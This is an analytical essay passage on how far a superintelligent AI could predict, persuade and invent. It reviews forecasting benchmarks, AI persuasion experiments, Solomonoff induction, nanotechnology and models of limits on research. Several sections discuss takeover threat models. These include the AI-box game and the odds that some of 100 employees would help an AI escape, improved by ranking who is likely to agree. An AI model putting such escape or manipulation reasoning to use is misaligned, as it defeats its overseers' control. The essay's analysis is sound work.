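R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when guessing the average. A simple baseline did almost as well using only four pieces of information: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

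A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and surveys miss a lot. Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues had much richer data for *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), because Denmark keeps records of jobs, pay, addresses and medical diagnoses for its whole population. They wrote each life as a sequence of events, much like the words in a sentence, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences with methods from language models. They then used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. It was right about 78% of the time and did better than the existing methods they compared it with.

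Half of the people in that test had died, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Deaths are much rarer in the general population. If 1,500 out of 100,000 people died within four years, and the model was right 78% of the time about both those who died and those who survived, it would correctly predict 1,170 deaths but also predict death for about 21,700 people who survived. Only about one in 20 of its predictions of death would be right. The model would be useful to an insurer, but it could not reliably predict which individuals would die.

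Newer systems try to imitate people's answers to questions rather than predict how their lives will turn out. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

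This is impressive, but the survey mostly covers stable attitudes and circumstances, which a two-hour interview is likely to reveal. Whether someone loses a job in six years also depends on employers, illnesses and chance meetings. More data about the person helps only a little in predicting these, and an observer would also need to model much of the surrounding society.

### Forecasting world events

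Forecasters of elections, wars and prices usually state probabilities, and the standard way to grade them is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

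ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts rank among the most accurate. It adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is a perfect score and 50 is an uninformed guess. Leaving the adjustment aside, someone who always gave a 76% chance to whatever then happened would score 76.

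*How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in an earlier round of ForecastBench the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters still had the highest overall index, 69.3, while a model from the forecasting company Lightning Rod scored 67.7 (Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*). In August, a system from Cassi AI led the superforecasters 76.6 to 75.6 on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

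One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

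A subtler problem is that everyone who answers a market question sees the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who simply copied this price would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. On these questions, the best AI and the best people seem about equally good at improving slightly on the market price.

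Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen score by holding live contests. The ten best bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots do not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines each group's answers into a team forecast. The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

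| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals gave the true outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did, and −0.26 means about 1.003 times. The summer difference could easily be luck. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but many of the bots' wins were larger. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

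On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which had hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). One developer of a forecasting AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but he is one winner picked out from a great many bettors. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth, had made 6% on $100,000 since June.

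#### Room above the best forecasters

Nobody knows how much better than people AI forecasters can become. The August 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents Daniel Reeves's case that there is little room for improvement. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenues. Most of the remaining error may have been due to chance.

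The blogger replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for instance by giving weak teams the first choice of new players. Geopolitical questions vary much more in difficulty, so there is more for a good forecaster to know. The blogger puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence so far shows AI reaching only the human level.

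To steer events, a system would also need a harder kind of forecast, of what would happen under each action it could take. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why ordinary forecasts don't provide this. An AI might correctly predict that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election, because a weak economy helps the opposition win. It would be a mistake to conclude that a Democratic victory weakens the economy.

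When the Forecasting Research Institute tested "if" questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, researchers there thought AI was still behind superforecasters on such questions. They plan to measure causal forecasting in the strategy game Freeciv because, unlike with a real election, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

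Forecasters also have trouble predicting events that break with the past. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

### How persuasive AI is

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. After a conversation in which the model argued for a statement, participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. The most persuasive set-up raised agreement by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had initially disagreed.

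The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- Training it specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%. In one method, a second model guessed how persuasive each of several draft replies would be, and the chatbot sent the best one.
- Telling it to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to persuade.
- Using ten times as much computing power to train the model added about 1.6 points.
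- Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than one point.

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) notes that, with the right training, very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as large commercial ones. A few companies are therefore unlikely to keep exclusive control of persuasive AI.

The weak effect of tailoring is some evidence against the idea that an AI would control people by modelling each of them. The models in the experiment had little information about each participant, so a system with years of someone's messages might do better. But the models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, and nothing in these results suggests that each person has a particular message that would override their judgement.

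The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

#### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people, including debaters and canvassers, who could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and researched them in advance. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows each group's effect in points, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

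| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

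The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

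This is an example of the argument from speed and copies more than the argument from superhuman insight. It also suggests a limit, because people can only read so fast. All of the conversations took place in writing, so the experiments left out the voice and face that a canvasser can use at the door.

Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of conversations in the 2025 experiments also faded, although roughly 40% of it remained after a month.

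#### Votes, money and behaviour

Opinions about political candidates are harder to change than opinions about policy issues. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports a study of more than 2,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This shift was much smaller than those on policy issues, but several times as large as the effect of a typical political advertisement.

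AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. In the 2026 contest with canvassers, some participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, though their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Four and a half months later, when participants faced a new decision about giving, neither effect was detectable.

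### A prediction made in 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

As of December 2026, the forecasting half of the prediction barely holds, because AI has caught up with a team of professional forecasters but hasn't clearly passed it. The bots' score rose from −20 to nearly zero in about a year, so the prediction could fail within a season or two, unless people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

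The half of the prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. AI has beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers, and many people would have said that this proved the prediction wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor had specified persuasion against people's interest, because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. They had already dismissed an earlier test that used donations, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to a gift of at most £1.

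Fraud is a better test. In a 2024 phishing experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers emails meant to get them to click on a link. About 54% clicked when AI had written a personalised email, the same as when human experts had written one, and 12% clicked on ordinary spam. Models that are now old therefore matched trained people at a mild form of deception. But clicking on a link is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings or helping an AI to escape.

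In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried something closer to the extreme case by playing an AI locked in a box and trying to persuade volunteers, over text chat, to let him out. By his own account he succeeded three times out of five, although the volunteers had agreed to pay or give up money if they let him out. He never published the conversations, and the volunteers were only playing a game, so this is weak evidence about what real guards would do. But it does show that people who are sure they can't be persuaded are sometimes wrong.

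### Chaos in the brain

An AI that tested its messages on a simulated person would need the simulation to respond as the real person does, and chaos in the brain may prevent this. AI Impacts reports that single nerve cells, small networks of them and the networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. When they are chaotic, even a copy of the brain as exact as physics allows would soon behave differently from the original.

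Heninger and Johnson conclude that precise, long-term control over people might be harder to gain than many accounts of superintelligence assume. AI Impacts goes further and suggests that the best possible model of a person might be a set of rules of thumb, like the ones we get by imagining ourselves in someone else's place. Such rules might predict behavior better than a detailed simulation, as historical averages do for long-range weather.

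As AI Impacts acknowledges, the argument from chaos in the brain seems to imply that people are less predictable than they are. Most employees will turn up for work on Monday, whatever their individual nerve cells do beforehand. Some parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and chaos in other parts may average out. Nobody has worked out how much the chaos affects decisions that matter, such as whether a guard opens a door.

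A persuader also doesn't have to plan a whole conversation in advance. It can adjust after each answer, like the machine that nudges a pinball after every bounce. Chaos is therefore a weak objection to the idea that a chatbot could persuade someone it talks to every day.

AI Impacts suggests studying the most effective brainwashing people have managed, though it has not done so. During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors held American prisoners for up to three years, controlled their food, sleep and company, and put many of them through political indoctrination. About 3,700 prisoners went home and 21 refused to. A superintelligence might do much better, but it would start from a method that mostly failed under nearly ideal conditions.

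### People who react to predictions

People can change their behaviour when they hear a forecast about themselves. Someone who learns that an AI expects her to order coffee can order tea and make the forecast false. A forecast can also come true because people believe it, as when customers warned that a bank will fail withdraw so much money that it fails.

With large groups, a forecaster can often allow for the reaction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even if everyone responds to it. Suppose that 60% of voters would choose candidate A if there were no forecast, and that A loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast puts A above 50%. If p is the published forecast in per cent, A's actual share is

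f(p) = 60 − 0.5 × (p − 50)

A forecast of 60% would bring A's share down to 55% and so turn out wrong, but a forecast of 56.7% would produce a share of 56.7%. At least one such self-consistent forecast always exists if the actual share, f(p), changes without jumps as the published forecast, p, changes. Both range from 0 to 100, so the curve of f(p) must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere.

The woman choosing between coffee and tea does not meet this condition, because her choice jumps from one to the other. A forecaster can be right about her only by keeping the forecast secret or by giving odds. To use the method on voters, a forecaster must also know how they will react to the forecast, which is hard to learn if they have never seen one like it.

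Markets are even harder to predict. AI Impacts calls them "anti-inductive" because traders look for patterns in prices and tend to remove them by trading on them. An AI that found a reliable pattern could profit at first, but its trades would weaken the pattern, and so would trades by rival AIs looking for it.

### Competing persuaders and limited exposure

The experiments above gave people one persuader at a time, but in an election campaign the other side responds. If both sides use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models would still have power, since they could decide which positions their AI will argue for.

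Persuasion also requires people to take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. Some were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users listen to an argument.

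Open conversations would have little effect on a country if few people had them. In an October 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 8% of American adults had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports. If every one of them had such a conversation and moved by 21 percentage points, the national average would move by about 1.7 points. But the number of users may grow. In a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, which the newspaper also describes, 36% voluntarily exposed themselves to persuasion by asking a chatbot to help them choose a Senate candidate.

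Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is some reason to doubt that they have it, but a shift of a point or two is very hard to detect in an election, where many other things also change. People can also learn to resist persuasion. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a brief lesson offers some protection.

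### Steering some people, or the average

People who worry about AI persuasion can accept nearly all of this and still argue that power has never required control over everyone. Tadepalli describes the fear that an AI unable to act in the world by itself could first convince some people to act for it. An AI that talks with a billion people and wins over one in 100,000 would have 10,000 helpers, and it wouldn't have to know in advance who they would be.

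The same arithmetic applies to a guarded system. If each of 100 employees had a 1% chance of agreeing to help the AI escape, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But the AI would have to ask all 100, and on average 99 would refuse, any of whom could report it. The AI would do much better if it could tell beforehand who was likely to agree. To do that, it would have to predict individuals' behavior, but only well enough to rank them. Life2vec, for example, can identify a group at higher risk of death even though it predicts individual deaths poorly.

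Averages are also easier to predict than individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. An AI could therefore test thousands of slogans on a simulated public and choose one that would work slightly better on average, without knowing how any particular voter would respond.

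A small average effect can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The one-point change from stealth persuasion would have been far more than enough to change the result, if it had carried over from policy opinions to votes. But most elections aren't that close, so an AI would need to predict which ones will be, or influence a great many of them.

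These replies make a good case that AI could gain influence without godlike foresight, particularly if one company or government controlled the chatbots that most people use. The claim that AI could reliably control a chosen person is much stronger, and the experiments don't come close to showing it. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. More than half of those who talked with the AI still didn't support the policy, although they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

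## Learning and inventing with few experiments

A system that persuades people can work from what others have already written. To invent something new, such as a weapon or a cure, it may also need undiscovered facts, which people usually get from slow experiments. In stories about godlike AI, the system needs hardly any experiments. It works out the laws of nature from very little data and designs machines that work the first time.

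### *That Alien Message*

The best-known version of this claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at the Earth. After about seven weeks, astronomers have four million bits of data, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later. By then people have guessed that the pictures show objects in a space with five dimensions. From the third picture, they learn how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

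The senders are slow, rather dim aliens who run the Earth's universe as a simulation. People study the aliens' psychology, talk them into providing internet access and read their physics papers. They then order proteins from the aliens' laboratories and trick someone into mixing them. The proteins assemble into tiny machines that build better machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years on Earth, so people in the story think roughly 60 billion times as fast as the aliens.

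The people stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

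But the people in the story have much more evidence than a few pictures, because they read about the aliens' experiments and use the aliens' laboratories. The plot fits a weaker claim, that a vast mind could learn far more from existing data than the people who collected it.

### What ideal inference promises

Yudkowsky's standard for making full use of data is Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence score, learns in this way. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

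1. Consider every computer program that could be producing the data.
2. Give a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L.
3. Drop every program whose output conflicts with the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by a vote of the remaining programs, according to their weights.

A simple proof shows that this works well. Suppose the shortest program that produces the data is 1,000 bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2^−1000 and keeps it, because it is never wrong. Each time the vote is wrong, the total weight falls by at least half, because the programs behind the wrong answer held at least that much and now drop out. The total starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes it is at most 2^−m. But it never falls below the correct program's 2^−1000, so the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continue.

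Genewein and colleagues note that no other method learns from less data, on average across all computable worlds. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. He replies that something limited can still be enormous, like the power of a supernova.

No machine can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing any output. No general procedure can identify all of them (the halting problem), so the third step never ends. A time limit for each program would make the method computable, but still far too slow to use. Even a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the physical limit since the Big Bang, could not have got far beyond programs of 300 bits, which is less than 40 letters of text.

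Real systems therefore have to take shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation of the ideal, and that the approximation improves with scale.

Even AIXI, a theoretical model of the best possible learner, would need to do experiments, though fewer than people do. It tries an unfamiliar action whenever the reward it expects to gain later from what it learns exceeds the reward it gives up now.

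### Relativity from a falling apple

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the claim about the apple in detail. Titotal concedes that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. Two might be enough to guess that the red patch is a solid object turning in three-dimensional space, and three could suggest that it is accelerating. After that, the value of each new frame falls quickly, and frame 2,001 would reveal almost nothing new.

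The main difficulty is that many theories predict the same frames:

- The ground pulls all objects down equally.
- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards.
- Objects have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Masses attract each other, and an enormous mass lies out of sight below the picture.

Newton's theory is the last of these. It needs an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, so a learner that favours simple explanations would rank it low. Suppose a program for the first theory is 100 bits long and one for Newton's is 200. Solomonoff induction then starts with odds of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, in favour of the first theory. If both programs predict the same pixels, seeing more frames doesn't change those odds.

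A second apple would make Newton's law of gravity look less likely, because the two apples visibly fall side by side and not towards each other. Titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre. (Titotal's figure for the distance is ten times smaller, because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

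The evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder to obtain, and a video of an apple doesn't show it. Mercury's orbit turns a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

Titotal also asked readers to study one picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

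Yudkowsky can reply that he only said general relativity would be under consideration, but this makes the claim nearly empty, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it sees any data. A better defence is that Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and the force felt in an accelerating spaceship, so a clever observer of falling apples might have the same idea. The observer would still have no reason to rely on it until some observation ruled out the alternatives.

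A real AI would have read all of published physics, as titotal acknowledges, so it wouldn't need to deduce relativity from an apple. But it would still face the problem of rival theories on questions that existing data don't settle, such as whether a new molecule is poisonous.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The tiny machines at the end of Yudkowsky's story come from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers". These machines, the size of large molecules, would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to form a bond. An assembler could also copy itself. If copying took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours. An AI that invented such a machine could soon make almost anything, which is why the idea appears in so many accounts of a sudden takeover.

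#### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in December 2003 in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, gives his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there is no room around them for enough fingers to control each one. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved would stick to the finger. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

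Drexler answered in an open letter that his assemblers would have no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together to react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes (the molecular machines that build proteins in cells) do. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, so machines like them could never make steel or silicon crystals. In a 2004 letter described in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to defend the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. He was right to question it, since chemists make many compounds without water and some enzymes work in other liquids.

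#### Experiments since 2025

Experiments have now settled part of the dispute. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a microscope that uses a single molecule both to image a surface and to alter it. The researchers first used a molecule capped with an iodine atom to image a silicon surface covered in hydrogen. They then removed the iodine, which made the molecule reactive, and brought it to a chosen hydrogen atom. The hydrogen moved to the molecule, and a second image confirmed that it had left the surface.

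In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Kirby (2026) went on to build structures, placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites and adding further pairs to lengthen them into chains. In June, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) that they could also add carbon to bare silicon and remove individual silicon atoms.

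These results refute the general claim that fat and sticky fingers make positional chemistry impossible, but they are still very far from an assembler. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 176 billion atoms. At one atom a minute, a microscope would need more than 300,000 years to build it. Nobody has made a machine of this kind that can copy itself.

The history supports both sides of the dispute over the value of pure thought. In 1991 Charles Musgrave and colleagues calculated that a tool ending in two carbon atoms should be able to pull hydrogen off a surface. The 2025 experiment, which used a molecule ending in such a pair, showed 34 years later that they were right. But we can't infer from the delay how long a superintelligence would have taken, because few people worked on the problem and they had little money.

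Titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) considered whether an AI could invent this technology quickly, before any of these experiments. Titotal stressed that doubts about this one proposed weapon do not debunk AI risk as a whole. Yudkowsky's story also starts from proteins, which laboratories can already make to order.

### Factors that limit the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei treats intelligence as economists treat labour or land, as one input whose value depends on the others. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help once it runs out of planes. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, then lists what might slow their research.

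| Limiting factor | Example | What might ease it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests in glassware that replace tests on animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Better-run trials |
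| Physical laws | The speed of light | Nothing |

Amodei expects the first four factors to limit a superintelligence severely at first, and expects it to find ways around some of them later. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that extra intelligence would hardly matter.

His main example is biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and he thinks they could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a general editing tool for another 25 years. This suggests that a lack of ideas delayed CRISPR. It is weaker evidence about future discoveries, because we can recognise an overlooked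 discovery only after someone has made it, and we easily forget the many ideas that would have failed.

Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. A commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that he describes the equivalent of very fast top scientists, and argued that nothing would stop AI from becoming radically smarter than that. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will keep improving, but that the other factors will eventually limit what the improvement achieves.

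### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on such limits. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, separates three inputs:

- Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing hypotheses that tests will confirm, for a given amount of knowledge and computing.
- Knowledge (K) is what a system can look up without doing experiments or breaking in anywhere.
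- Control (C) is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take.

Each runs from 0 to 1, and they combine into a formula for what the system can achieve in the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term represents new discoveries, which need all three inputs. The second represents following known recipes, and the third represents authority alone, like that of a dictator of ordinary ability. Luuk concludes that governments should worry more about AI's control and knowledge than about its intelligence. But the formula can't support this ranking, because the ranking is built in. When no input can exceed 1, IKC can never be larger than KC, and KC can never be larger than C. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

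#### The speed-up limit

Luuk's simulation is more informative. An agent works through a list of hypotheses, most of them useless, and some can't be tested until others have been confirmed. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance that it picks a useful one is

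β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 55% and 95%, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If 5% are useful, it is 6.2 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches but never exceeds the ratio of the two agents' intelligence, which is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

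The table shows the average time the agents took to find everything useful. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In the rows with approvals, ten key steps take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one.

| Setting | Regular (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Ideal (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
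| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Approvals slow down the superintelligent agent most, because it wastes so little time on anything else. In the digital setting, approvals make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long.

The limit on the speed-up depends on how Luuk measures intelligence. Since β can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one at 0.1. If a human scientist were at 0.001, the limit would be a thousand times as fast as the scientist. Nobody has measured β for a person or a machine. The simulated agents also choose from a fixed list of hypotheses, so even a brilliant one can't come up with a new one.

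The gap between 902 and 9.4 comes almost entirely from the assumption about test times. The ideal agent needs about nine tests in either setting, and Luuk made each physical test a hundred times as long.

### Shortening the tests

Luuk considers the fixed time per test the model's strongest structural assumption. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent a faster way to test, but argues that people would have to validate the new method by experiment, which also takes time.

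This reply supports less of the conclusion than it seems to. Suppose the ideal agent spends one extra test of 100 units developing a method that makes every later test ten times faster. Its nine tests then take 90 units instead of 900, for a total of 190. Even if developing the method took five tests of 100 units, the total would be 590. Luuk concedes that better instruments could speed up later tests and that his simulation leaves this out. In Amodei's account, most progress in biology comes from new instruments and techniques.

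#### Parallel experiments

The simulated agents also run one test at a time, whereas a real laboratory can run thousands at once. Parallel tests save the most time when they don't depend on each other's results, as when a company tries 1,000 compounds. If each experiment needs the result of the one before, a thousand laboratories finish no sooner than one. Parallel testing also can't shorten a single long test. Finding out whether a drug is still safe after five years takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the later harm.

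Luuk adds that running huge numbers of experiments takes money, equipment and permission, which count as control in his model. His point is fair for an AI acting alone, but less so for one that a drug company or government wants to help.

#### Simulation and protein structures

Simulation can replace some experiments where people already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to apply them, as when engineers test an aircraft wing on a computer. It works much less well for living organisms, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can simulate economies or the weather precisely enough either.

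Protein folding was once often cited as a problem too hard to compute. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict many of these shapes in minutes, nearly as accurately as experiments. This step of Yudkowsky's story largely came true, and sooner than many biologists expected.

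But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and it couldn't have learned the same thing from three frames. The story supports a weaker claim, that AlphaFold got far more out of old experiments than anyone had before.

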